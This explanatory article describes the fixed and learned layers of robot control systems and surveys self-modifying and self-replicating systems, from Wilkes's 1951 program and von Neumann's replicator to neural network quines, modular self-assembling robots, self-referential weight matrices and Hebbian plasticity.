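# Robots That Learn and Change Themselves, and the Idea of a Fixed Program

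## What is fixed and what can change in a robot's control system

A robot's control system comprises everything between its sensors and its motors: the computers, their software, and the numbers that the software uses. Engineers finish a classical factory robot's control system before delivery, and it does not change afterwards. In a learning robot, part of the control system keeps changing in response to what happens to the robot. Some robots adjust the numbers inside a neural network as they practise a task. Others rebuild a model of their own body after damage, and a few run control code that a language model has rewritten. Researchers have also trained neural networks to output a copy of their own weights.

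These cases all bear on the common idea that a robot behaves by executing a program fixed by its designer. This idea, like the older claim that a machine only does what people programmed it to do, is accurate enough for a washing machine. For robots that learn, its accuracy depends largely on what "program" means. The word usually means the instructions that people wrote for the machine. Some authors also count the numbers that learning produces, in which case nobody wrote part of the robot's program.

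### The layers of a control system

A learning robot has roughly seven layers. From most to least fixed, they are hardware, written code, architecture, learning rule and reward, parameters, stored memories, and behaviour.

Hardware means the motors, joints, sensors and onboard computers. Wear, damage and repair change it; software does not.

Written code is the layer people usually mean by a robot's program. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on Stanford courses, describe it as many components running side by side at different rates. In their example of a small drone, the object detector processes about 30 camera images a second, the 3D map updates about twice a second, a planner produces new trajectories about 10 times a second, and the flight controller runs about 200 times a second. Engineers once wrote nearly all these components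 by hand, from explicit descriptions of how the robot and its surroundings interact. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, describes a shift from those descriptions to models that learn from data.

Even a robot that relies on learned models needs ordinary software around them, often called a harness, which determines when each model runs and with which inputs. For example, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition on simulated chores, used one learned policy for most of the tasks and routed 14 others to an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra.

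A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with another number called its bias, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of units. The network's architecture is the number of units and layers and the connections between units. Designers normally choose the architecture and then keep it fixed. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, usually written θ. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) uses a toy network with 42 weights and 10 biases, and stresses that the output depends on all of these numbers as well as on the input. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore respond entirely differently to the same picture.

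The learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into new parameters. In many robots it uses a reward, a number that scores how well the robot is doing. Designers choose both, usually before the robot starts operating.

Stored memories are records that the system writes while it runs and reads again later. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, counts as memory only what a system writes at run time, keeps from one task to the next and retrieves. This definition excludes trained weights and notes that the system discards at the end of an attempt. A memory can change what a robot does without changing any parameters, because the policy receives the stored record as an extra input.

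A robot's behaviour changes from moment to moment even if nothing else about it does. With entirely fixed parameters, it can turn left at one obstacle and right at another, so different behaviour in different situations is not evidence of learning. It is a sign of learning when the robot responds differently to the same observation than it did before.

The order of the layers describes common practice, but some robots depart from it. Many robots now leave the factory with parameters that are frozen after training, which makes them as fixed as code. Jena and colleagues also cover systems that reverse the order, in which a language model with frozen weights writes and revises the robot's control code.

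### From observation to action

The function that turns what a robot senses into what it does is its policy. In symbols,

a = π_θ(o)

where o is the observation, a the action, and π_θ the policy with parameters θ. When an engineer holds θ fixed, the formula describes a robot in operation. Learning adds a second formula:

θ ← U(θ, experience)

The arrow means "replace the old value with the new one", and U is the learning rule. Designers write U but not the θ it produces, which depends on the robot's experience.

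The most common form of U is gradient descent. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. For each parameter, the training software computes how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The step size depends on a constant called the learning rate, which *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) notes people normally set by hand before training begins. Too large a value makes the procedure overshoot, and too small a value makes it very slow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the step for any single weight depends on the weights across the whole network, so the same experience can change two networks differently if their earlier training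 left them with different weights.

Gradient descent in this form requires a known desired output, which is often unavailable for a robot. Nobody can write down the correct current for each motor at each millisecond of a walk, but it is easy to observe whether the robot fell over. Reinforcement learning uses that kind of evidence. The robot tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, and the learning rule makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Gammelli and colleagues give the basic version as θ ← θ + α∇V(θ), where V(θ) is the expected total reward for a robot with parameters θ, ∇V(θ) is the direction in parameter space in which V rises fastest, and α is the learning rate. Each step aims to increase reward, whereas gradient descent aims to reduce loss. Rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the learning rule has to spread the credit over a whole sequence of actions.

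### Where the parameters come from

The largest robot policies today are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a verbal instruction such as "fold the towel" and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(A_t | o_t) in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works. The observation o_t contains the images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's own joints at time t, and A_t is a short run of future actions. The vertical bar indicates that the policy gives probabilities for actions, and the system then draws from these. The simpler a = π_θ(o) leaves out this randomness. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most also lack memory, so they act only on the current observation.

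A VLA starts with the architecture and trained weights of a model that has already learned from images and text, according to *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Developers then train it further on recorded robot movements. Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, a VLA released in 2024. A robot that runs such a model has therefore learned its behaviour from the experience of other machines and people, and that learning ended before the robot began work.

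Developers choose which parameters can change. In version N1.5 of GR00T, NVIDIA's model line for humanoid robots, they kept the vision-language part frozen and trained the rest. In N1.6 they unfroze the top four layers of the vision-language part.

Engineers can train a robot's policy offline or online. Offline training updates the policy from a stored dataset or in a simulator, before the robot works or between periods of work. For example, *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) first fitted a mathematical model of a soft robot's movements to recorded data, then froze the model and trained the policy entirely against it, so the policy never moved the physical robot while learning. Online learning updates the policy from data that arrive as the robot operates.

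In most existing systems, learning takes place entirely offline, according to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took policies from simulation and continued training them on three real machines: a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. Each robot ran for a fixed number of steps, the software updated the networks from the collected data, and a person put the robot back in its starting position. The arm had learned to lift a cube in simulation but often failed to do so in reality, and after roughly ten minutes of this training its success rate was almost perfect. The "online" training included short pauses for computation, and people still had to stand by for resets and safety.

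### Two robots with the same code

A very small example is enough to separate the layers. Two robots, A and B, have the same gripper and run identical code. Their policy has a single weight w, and they grip every object with force w. At the start w = 0. After each attempt the robot tightens its grip until the object stops slipping, records the force that this took as the target, and applies the rule

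w ← w + 0.5(target − w)

Robot A works with objects that need a force of 2. Its weight goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 1.75. Robot B works with objects that need a force of 6, and its weight goes from 0 to 3, then to 4.5, then to 5.25.

| Layer | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | gripper with slip sensor | the same |
| Written code | grip, measure, update | the same |
| Architecture | one weight | the same |
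| Learning rule | move halfway to the target | the same |
| Parameter after three trials | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Stored memories | none | none |
| Behaviour at the next object | grips with force 1.75 | grips with force 5.25 |

The rule is a simple case of gradient descent. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(target − w)², its slope with respect to w is −(target − w), and a step against that slope with a learning rate of 0.5 gives the update above. Gammelli and colleagues use a rule of the same form, V ← V + α(G − V), to estimate how much reward a robot can expect from a given situation. Each update moves the estimate V part of the way towards G, the reward that the robot went on to collect. Learning is easier for the grippers than for most reinforcement learners because their sensor gives the correct force, whereas a reward would only indicate whether the object stayed in the hand.

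An engineer who has only the code can work out how the weight depends on the targets. After three trials with targets t₁, t₂ and t₃, the weight must be 0.125t₁ + 0.25t₂ + 0.5t₃. If the targets are all equal, it will have covered seven eighths of the distance to them after three trials and 99.9 per cent after ten. The engineer can also be sure that neither robot will ever learn to tilt its wrist, because none of the parameters represents the wrist. But she cannot tell whether a given robot grips with 1.75 or 5.25 without reading the weight itself or consulting a record of the objects that the robot has handled.

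If the robots had swapped places before the first trial, each would have ended up with the other's numbers. If they swap after the third, robot B grips its first light object with a force of 5.25, more than twice what is needed, while robot A drops its first heavy one. Three trials later, B's force is about 2.41. Robot A's was 1.75 after three trials with the same objects, and the difference comes from B's earlier trials with heavy objects.

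The idea of a program fixed by the designer partly fits these robots. The designer fixed the starting value, the factor 0.5, the meaning of "target" and the rule that only one number may change, but did not choose the grip force that each robot now uses.

### Wilkes and the program that changed itself

Learning robots are recent, but programs that change themselves are about as old as the stored-program computer. Such a computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can operate on both. Maurice Wilkes, director of the University Mathematical Laboratory at Cambridge (The Spectator, 1951), gave a clear example in a magazine article, *Can Machines Think?* (1951). It concerns the old British currency, in which a pound had 240 pence and a shilling had 12.

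The program converts a number of pence into pounds, shillings and pence. It subtracts 240 repeatedly until another subtraction would give a negative result, then prints how many times it has subtracted. Next, it changes the 240 in its own instructions to 12 and runs them again on the remainder. With 1,000 pence, the first pass subtracts 240 four times and leaves 40, and the second subtracts 12 three times and leaves 4. The answer is 4 pounds, 3 shillings and 4 pence.

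Wilkes concluded from this that a machine able to change one operation can change others, and might go on until "little or nothing is left of the original programme". The changes could also depend on data from outside the machine. Yet he described all such changes as happening "in ways laid down by the programmer". He illustrated this with a machine that decodes Morse code by looking up each character in a list. A programmer can have it count how often each letter occurs and move the common letters to the top, so that it speeds up after a few sentences and adapts again when the language changes. The method would fail if alternate sentences came in different languages, unless the programmer had planned for that too.

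Wilkes also imagined a more general program that an operator could teach any subject by typing approval or disapproval after each reply. The machine would modify its program to gain as much approval as possible. Reinforcement learning now does something similar, using a reward. In 1951 Wilkes knew of no detailed proposal for building such a program, and he regarded it as a far harder problem.

### Changing parameters, changing code and making a copy

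Reports of machines that "rewrite themselves" often conflate three operations that have different effects. The grippers change a parameter, which is a number their instructions operate on, while the instructions themselves stay the same from the first day to the last. Nearly all robot learning works this way.

Changing code means altering the instructions. Jena and colleagues describe robots whose language model writes a control program, runs it, reads what went wrong and writes a better one, without changing the model's weights. The new program can include steps that the earlier one lacked, whereas a new value of w can only make the grip firmer or looser. The boundary between code and data is not always sharp. Wilkes's 240 was part of an instruction, so he called replacing it a change of programme. A programmer today would probably store the number separately and call replacing it a change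 of data, although the machine would print the same result either way.

Making a copy need not change the original. Before training began, As and colleagues ran a fixed copy of the arm's initial policy for 20 attempts to collect data, and the policy was the same afterwards. But a copy can greatly change how the machine that receives it behaves. If an engineer writes robot B's weight of 5.25 into a third gripper, that gripper will hold heavy objects nearly as firmly as they require, even though it has never touched one.

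## Self-replication: networks that output their own weights and robots that copy themselves

The engineer in the gripper example made the copy herself, by writing one robot's weight into another. A self-replicating system makes its own copy, or at least does much of the work. Researchers have built such systems out of neural networks, where the copy consists of numbers, and out of robot modules, where it is a physical object. Many of these researchers refer to a design that the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out by 1948.

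### Von Neumann's machine and the quine

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, explains how von Neumann's machine copies itself by using its plan in two ways. The machine has a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit that coordinates them, plus an information tape that describes all three. The building unit reads the tape as instructions and assembles a new set of units. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the duplicate goes to the new machine. Because the copying unit can duplicate any tape, the tape doesn't need to describe itself. This avoids an infinite regress, in which the plan would have to contain a plan of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on.

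Von Neumann wanted self-reproducing machines that could evolve until they solved hard problems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with a fourth module, D, which does work unrelated to reproduction. A random change to the description of D produces a descendant that behaves differently and can still reproduce, but if the description of the three core units is damaged, the descendant cannot reproduce.

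Before his death in 1957, von Neumann completed a detailed design for a self-replicating machine only in a simulated world of square cells. One machine and its tape would have filled about 200,000 cells, and a simplified version first ran on a computer in 1995. The design left out fuel, energy and repair, which a physical machine would need.

A quine solves the same puzzle on a much smaller scale. It is a computer program that prints its own source code, and Douglas Hofstadter named it after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. This one is in the language Python:

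```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (%r) where the template belongs. The second line prints the template with its own text in the gap. The program uses the stored text twice, once as a layout to follow and once as plain data, much as von Neumann's machine uses its tape.

### A network that predicts its own weights

In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a neural network to output its own weights. They regard the weights as the network's source code, so they use "program" in a broad sense that includes numbers nobody wrote.

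A network cannot output all its weights at once, because it always has more weights than outputs. If the last layer has 100 inputs and 10 outputs, that layer alone has 1,000 weights. Adding outputs does not help, since each one adds another 100 weights. In general, a layer with A inputs and B outputs has A × B weights, which is more than B whenever A is greater than 1.

Chang and Lipson therefore had the network output one weight at a time. Every weight has a coordinate c, its place in a numbered list. The network receives c and outputs its prediction of the weight at that place. Running the network once for each coordinate gives predictions for all the weights.

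Chang and Lipson gave the network each coordinate c as a one-hot code, a list with a 1 at position c and 0 everywhere else. The list has 20,100 entries, one for each of the network's parameters. If c were entered as an ordinary number, the network's output could change only gradually from one coordinate to the next, but neighbouring weights may differ greatly.

The long list brings back the size problem at the input. Connecting its 20,100 entries to 100 units takes about 2 million weights, far more than the list has entries, and each weight would need its own coordinate. Chang and Lipson set these weights to random numbers, forming a random projection that training never changes and the network never has to output. The network therefore reproduces only about 1 per cent of the numbers its output depends on. The 20,100 copied weights are also useless without the original projection, because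 they would give different predictions with another one.

The training software minimises the self-replicating loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between each weight and its prediction:

L = Σ (f_Θ(c) − Θ_c)²

Here Θ_c is the weight at coordinate c, f_Θ(c) is the network's prediction of it, and the sum runs over all coordinates. A perfect quine has a loss of zero. Unlike in ordinary training, the targets change, because every adjustment to the weights changes the numbers the network has to predict. Chang and Lipson held the targets constant during each pass through the coordinates and updated them afterwards.

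They also linked their design to von Neumann's argument. In their summary, a self-replicator needs three components, none of which can replicate alone: a description of itself, a mechanism that copies descriptions, and a mechanism that embeds the copying mechanism in the replicator. In the network, they identified the description with the coordinate system, the copying mechanism with the function the network computes, and the embedding mechanism with the random projection. The comparison is loose, because von Neumann's tape specifies the whole machine, whereas the coordinates are only addresses and contain no information about the weights.

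### How accurate the copies are

Chang and Lipson tried several kinds of gradient descent, and a variant called Adamax worked best. They then got a much lower loss with a procedure they call regeneration, in which software replaces every weight in the network with the network's own prediction of it, runs one round of Adamax training, and repeats both steps.

| Training | Self-replicating loss | Average error per weight |
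|---|---|---|
| None | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| Adamax, 100 passes | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| Regeneration with Adamax, 10 cycles | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

The errors are small even before training, because standard methods for setting initial weights keep a network's outputs at about the same scale as its inputs. The improvement from 0.067 to 0.040 is therefore modest, and Chang and Lipson asked whether the result should be called a quine. Regeneration strengthens the case for calling it one, but the method has a problem.

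A self-replicating network can end up as a "zero quine", a trivial solution in which all its weights are zero. It always outputs zero, so it predicts its own weights perfectly but does nothing else. A network with a single weight w shows why regeneration, which repeatedly replaces the weights with the network's predictions of them, tends towards this solution. If the fixed input is 0.8, the output is 0.8w, which equals w only when w is 0. If w starts at 5, it becomes 4, then 3.2, then 2.56, and approaches zero. With a fixed input of 1.2, it would grow without limit.

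Chang and Lipson saw the same collapse in the full network when they used regeneration alone. When they also trained the network in every cycle, the weights stayed roughly as large as those in ordinary networks, so the loss of 0.86 does not come from a zero quine.

Chang and Lipson also estimated how much more likely an accurate copy was with their network than by chance. On a logarithmic scale, the best network scored 10.06. Earlier estimates were below 0.69 for the self-copying tiles that Lionel Penrose described in 1959 and at least 46.05 for animals. To calculate the network's score, Chang and Lipson assumed that a random network's outputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, which they call a big assumption.

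Finally, they trained a network to perform a second task, recognising handwritten digits. After 30 passes it classified 90.41 per cent of new images correctly, against 96.33 per cent for an identical network trained only on digits. Adding self-replication therefore more than doubled the number of mistakes. Replication suffered even more, since its loss grew while classification kept improving. This made the combined loss fall at first and then rise, and the self-replication loss exploded if training continued.

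Chang and Lipson compare this to animals, which usually put survival before reproduction when the two conflict. But an animal that doesn't reproduce leaves no descendants, while this network's only penalty for replicating poorly was one term in a loss function the researchers wrote. The experiment shows that the two tasks compete for the same weights. It involved no selection between networks, so it provides little evidence about how evolution would resolve that competition.

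### Machinery outside the network

In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) doubts that these networks replicate themselves. He argues that a neural network quine depends on outside machinery for both training and replication, and that it cannot evolve if its only task is to output its own weights. He describes the experiments correctly. Software outside the network calculated the loss and changed the weights, and even in regeneration it queried the network for each prediction and wrote the result into place.

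Schmidgall's alternative is a program that contains its own training procedure. It reads its code into memory, creates a network with random weights, and trains the network to output the code one character at a time. The network's only inputs are its own previous output and some random noise. Once the network has reproduced the code, the program writes the text to a new file and runs it, and the new program starts again with a fresh network. Each generation inherits the code but not the learned weights, the reverse of Chang and Lipson's quine.

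To let the programs evolve, Schmidgall had each one leave two offspring with small random changes to four settings, including the learning rate and the number of hidden units. He did not score the programs or select the best ones. No more than 16 could run at once. When a new one would exceed that limit, a supervising program stopped one of the oldest, so slow learners risked being stopped before they had copied themselves. The first programs took 175 seconds on average to produce a copy, and over 500 programs the average fell to 41 seconds. The learning rate rose from 0.001 to about 0.015, and the average number of hidden units rose from 16 to 31.

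While they replicate, his programs need a computer, an operating system and software that can run their code, so his claim that they depend on nothing but themselves goes too far. Their evolution also depended on the supervising program. It could change only the four settings he had chosen, and he acknowledges that the programs' basic behaviour stayed the same across generations. He also concedes that a computer can easily copy any program by copying its memory. Copying with the network is slower, and the network's value lies in how it can change through variation and selection.

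### Stable copies and useful work

Later researchers focused on the original quine's copying errors and its difficulty doing anything besides copying itself. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition of replication that Thomas Gabor and colleagues proposed in 2019. The network receives each of its weights in turn, along with that weight's layer, cell and position, and outputs a new value for it. The network counts as an ε-fixpoint if every new value differs from the old one by less than a small margin ε.

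Repeatedly applying a random network to itself usually drives its weights to zero or infinity, as in the one-weight example. Gabor and colleagues found that networks trained on their own weights usually settled at useful fixpoints instead, with an ε of 10⁻⁷ or less. These copies are far more accurate than Chang and Lipson's, but the task is easier because the network receives the number it has to return. A network that returned this number unchanged would perfectly copy itself or any other network.

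Small errors also accumulate over generations. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) report in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* that neural network quines became "infertile" after some generations, meaning that imperfect copying had destroyed their ability to do the second task. They credit a 2021 remedy to Ettore Randazzo and colleagues, who trained networks so that a parent with slightly altered weights still produced a child close to the unaltered original. They did this partly by copying some of the weights exactly.

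Illium and colleagues tried to make replicators useful in groups. In their "organism network", a small network replaces each weight. Each of these "particles" has to multiply its input by a certain value, as a weight would, and also reproduce its own weights. When the organism had to add two numbers, all its particles learned both to multiply and to replicate.

With handwritten digits, only about a quarter of the particles became replicators, and the organism recognised just over 80 per cent of the images. Most of the replicators were connected to the edges of the image, which are nearly always blank. When the researchers removed all the replicators, accuracy barely changed, whereas removing the other particles destroyed it. Replication had succeeded mainly in particles that contributed little to recognition, which fits the competition that Chang and Lipson had observed. The main practical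 finding was a new way to identify weights that a network does not need. Training still came from outside, so the experiment does not resolve the point Schmidgall raised.

Pedersen and colleagues go further towards an answer by moving mutation into the network. They use hypernetworks, networks that output weights for other networks. Each individual in their population has one module that generates the weights of a policy and another that generates random changes to the individual's own weights. To produce offspring, software copies a parent exactly and adds the changes the parent generated. It then tests each individual's policy on a task, and the best third of the population become parents. The researchers solved the size problem much as Chang and Lipson had, with a random layer that never changes.

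One of their tests used a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. After 600 generations the researchers swapped left and right in the controls, and after 1,000 they swapped them back. In all ten runs the population recovered a perfect score both times, which none of five other evolutionary methods did consistently. The differences between individuals grew after each swap and shrank once good solutions had appeared. The researchers had not programmed a schedule for this, but they had built in adjustable mutation rates and a minimum amount of noise, so that mutation could never stop completely.

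They also evolved policies for a simulated four-legged robot, which scored above 2,000 points. Standing still earns about 1,000, and the maximum is around 4,000. Each policy's weights stayed the same throughout its test, so the improvement came from selection between individuals and not from learning by any one of them. Ordinary software still handled the copying, scoring and selection. The method is also computationally demanding, because the hypernetwork grows quickly with the size of the policy it has to generate.

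### Robots that pass on their parameters

Evolution can also take place in a group of real robots without any robot building another. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) called this *Embodied Evolution*. Each robot carries its own controller parameters and broadcasts them to nearby robots, more often if it is doing well at its task. A robot that receives them may replace its own parameters with them, making small random changes. If the grippers worked this way, robot B might broadcast its weight of 5.25 and robot A might end up with 5.3.

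The robots' bodies stay the same while successful parameters spread through the group. No central computer has to compare the robots or choose a winner, unlike in a fleet where a company trains one policy and sends it to every robot. The designers still decide what counts as doing well, which parameters exist, and how broadcasting and mutation work, but the values that spread depend on how the robots performed in their actual surroundings. Ordinary communication software copies the parameters, so the controllers don't have to predict their own weights.

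### Robots that assemble robots

In 2005 Lipson's laboratory, then at Cornell University, built a simple modular robot that could assemble another like itself, described in *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson, 2005). The modules are cubes about 10 centimetres wide with electromagnets on their faces. Each cube has two halves that can turn against each other along a diagonal cut, which lets a stack of cubes bend.

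Cornell's press release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a stack of four cubes copies itself. The stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes then pick up new ones from "feeding stations" and place them on the first. A stack cannot reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished robot helps by standing itself up.

The robot copies little besides the arrangement of its cubes. Each cube already contains a motor, magnets and, as Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports, a microprocessor with step-by-step instructions for replication. Nothing corresponds to von Neumann's copying unit, because the instructions are already in the parts. Power comes through contacts in the table, and people supply the cubes. Von Neumann warned in 1949 that if the parts are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at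 the moment of defining it". If they are too small, he thought, the designer gets stuck on questions that come before that of reproduction.

Lipson argued that self-replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. Rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and hardly at all in deep space. This is a reasonable reply to Schmidgall and anyone else who demands a replicator that needs nothing from outside. Lipson's argument also means that a claim of self-replication is informative only with a list of what the environment provides, and for the cubes this list includes almost everything that was hard to make.

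Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, later studied robots that grow by absorbing parts from their surroundings or from other robots (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024, *Robot Metabolism*). The robots may receive energy, more parts of the same kind, and help from robots made of those parts, but no other physical assistance. Each part, called a Truss Link, is a bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and has magnetic connectors at both ends. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards.

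In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66 per cent faster on a downhill slope. In another test, a robot dropped a link that had stood in for a dead one and replaced it with a link it had found.

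People controlled every physical experiment from a keyboard, either moving individual links or starting scripts written in advance. Over 37 attempts to fold the tetrahedron, the team moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator practised. The first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment. The researchers also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, in which the links moved at random without an operator. The flat shape appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs, but a tetrahedron never did. Wyder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that links moving at random could grow by themselves, given more time. The simulation does not rule this out, but their main evidence is the success of a practised human operator.

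In the experiment closest to reproduction, a tetrahedron robot with a walking stick stood on a raised platform, reached through a slot, and lifted a triangle and a star that had joined below. It held them up while they closed into a new tetrahedron. With the final set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The new robot had no walking stick, so it was not yet a complete copy and could not have helped another in the same way.

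All these machines need ready-made modules. *Self-Concern Across Scales*, an article on biologically inspired AI, notes that self-replicating robots have so far only assembled copies from supplied materials, whereas organisms continually produce their own parts. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes an attempt to build a machine that would extract material on the Moon and make its own parts, mainly by 3D printing. The developers describe physical self-replication as not yet achieved.

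### Whether any robot combines learning with both kinds of copying

No robot appears to have combined a self-replicating network, learning from experience and physical self-copying. The idea of a machine that both learns and reproduces is older than computers. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* describes a paper from about 1867 by the economist Alfred Marshall, who imagined a machine with a brain of wheels and connecting bands. A band would tighten whenever its two wheels moved together, so the machine would learn to associate things. Marshall added that the machine "might make others like itself", with slight accidental differences on which natural selection could act.

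Each system built since then has achieved part of this. Pedersen and colleagues' networks generate changes to their own copies and control a walking robot, but only in simulation. Embodied evolution uses physical robots and their real experience, but never makes a new body. The cubes and Truss Links assemble bodies but do not learn.

A learning, self-copying robot could do without the self-replicating network more easily than either of the other two elements. A network's parameters are already stored as numbers, which ordinary software can copy exactly in a moment. Building the body is much harder, and so is learning to control a body that keeps changing shape. Wyder and colleagues plan to use reinforcement learning to find useful shapes, move in each one and change between them. Their simulator was too slow for this, and they also expect difficulty transferring the learned controllers to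 real links, which slip on the carpet and get stuck in ways that the simulated ones do not.

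## Networks that change their own weights while running

A neural network quine predicts its own weights, but other software has to write the predictions into the network. Some other networks use their inputs to compute changes to their own weights, so each input can affect how they respond to the next one. Part of the learning rule U in θ ← U(θ, experience) is then stored in θ itself.

### Fast weights and the first self-referential network

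In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described pairs of networks in which one changes the weights of the other. The first network has slow weights, which stay fixed once training ends. At every step, it changes the second network's fast weights in response to the current input. Two copies of the pair with identical slow weights can therefore behave differently after different inputs.

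The slow network itself still follows a fixed procedure. A third network could change the slow weights, but its own weights would be fixed, and adding a fourth would only move the problem up another level. This hierarchy has no end, as Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. Schmidhuber, who is one of the paper's authors, had proposed a way out in 1992 and 1993. His self-referential weight matrix is a network that can change the same weights that compute the change. (A weight matrix is a table of weights with a column for each input and a row for each output.)

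The original design numbered every weight. Special outputs let the network select a weight by its number and change it, and special inputs let it read the weight's current value. Chang and Lipson's quine later numbered its weights in a similar way, but only to predict their values. Irie and colleagues found few if any practical studies of the 1990s design, and replaced the numbering with a method that changes the whole weight matrix at once. Like Chang and Lipson, they count a network's weights as its program.

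### One matrix that computes its own update

At each step, the modern version receives an input x and uses its weight matrix W three times.

1. It applies W to the input. The result has four parts: the output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β.
2. It applies W to the key, which gives v̄, the values that the matrix currently returns for that key.
3. It applies W to the query, which gives v, the values that the matrix should return for the key in future.

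It then updates the matrix:

W ← W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function σ converts β into a number between 0 and 1. Before each use of W, the function φ converts the input, key or query into positive numbers that add up to 1. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second, which gives a table the same size as W.

This has the same form as the grippers' rule, w ← w + 0.5(target − w), but the matrix itself produces the target, the number that replaces 0.5, and the key, which determines how much each column changes.

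With two inputs and two outputs, the matrix needs seven rows: two each for the output, key and query, and one for the learning rate. The two output rows form a 2 × 2 block, which might start as

```
4   0
0   8
```

Suppose that the other five rows have produced φ(k) = (0.75, 0.25), φ(q) = (0.25, 0.75) and σ(β) = 0.5. For the key, the block returns 4 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 3 and 0 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.25 = 2, so v̄ = (3, 2). For the query it returns v = (1, 6). The difference is (−2, 4), and half of that is (−1, 2). Multiplying these two numbers by 0.75 and 0.25 gives the change to the block:

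```
−0.75   −0.25
 1.5     0.5
```

Adding this to the old block gives the new one:

```
3.25   −0.25
1.5     8.5
```

For the input φ(x) = (0.5, 0.5), the output was (2, 4) before the update and would now be (1.5, 5). The other five rows change by the same formula, so the same input will also produce a different key, query and learning rate, which changes how the network will learn.

Engineers choose the formula, and gradient descent sets the starting matrix, W₀, by training the network on many tasks. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) calls W₀ the only trainable part of such a layer and the "seed" of its self-modification.

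Irie and colleagues compared their self-referential network with a fast-weight network whose slow weights stay frozen. When each network had to learn five new image categories from one example of each, both classified 47.0 per cent of new images correctly. When the task changed without warning from recognising handwritten characters to recognising photographs, the self-referential network outperformed the fast-weight network on the photographs, scoring 53.3 per cent against 50.4.

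In a third test, the networks played new levels of six video games. The self-referential network scored 20.0 on a normalised scale, the fast-weight network 18.6, and a version with self-modification removed 15.3. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the weights change at all. The extra gain from self-reference was smaller than the variation between test results. None of these experiments involved a robot.

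### Connections that change with their own activity

Hebbian plasticity is a simpler way for a running network to change. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection in the brain changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, an idea often summarised as "neurons that fire together, wire together". A common version for artificial networks is

Δw = η(A·oᵢ·oⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

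Here Δw is the change in the weight, oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities at the two ends of the connection, and η is its learning rate. If η is 0.1, A is 1 and the other coefficients are 0, activities of 0.5 and 0.8 raise the weight by 0.04. If the sign of one activity is reversed, the weight falls by 0.04 instead. B and C each add a change that depends on the activity at only one end, and D adds a change that doesn't depend on activity. The rule uses no reward or target.

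In *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, Najarro and Risi (2020) gave every connection in a network its own version of this rule. The network controlled a simulated four-legged robot and had 12,288 connections, each with five numbers (A, B, C, D and η), or 61,440 in total. Najarro and Risi evolved these numbers rather than the weights. At each step of evolution they tested 500 slightly different sets and moved the numbers towards those that made the robot walk further. The weights started at random values in every test and then changed at every time step.

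During evolution, the robot had either an undamaged body or a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested it with a damaged left front leg, which it had never had. They compared its network with one whose weights they had evolved directly and then frozen. The table gives the average distance the robot walked with the best networks.

| Body | Used in evolution? | Hebbian network | Fixed weights |
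|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | no | 452 | 68 |

The Hebbian network coped much better with the new damage but walked shorter distances with both familiar bodies. With the new damage, its results varied widely and only some of the evolved rules worked at all. The robot began each test with random weights and one of the three bodies, so any damage was present from the start. The weights usually took 30 to 80 time steps to reach good values.

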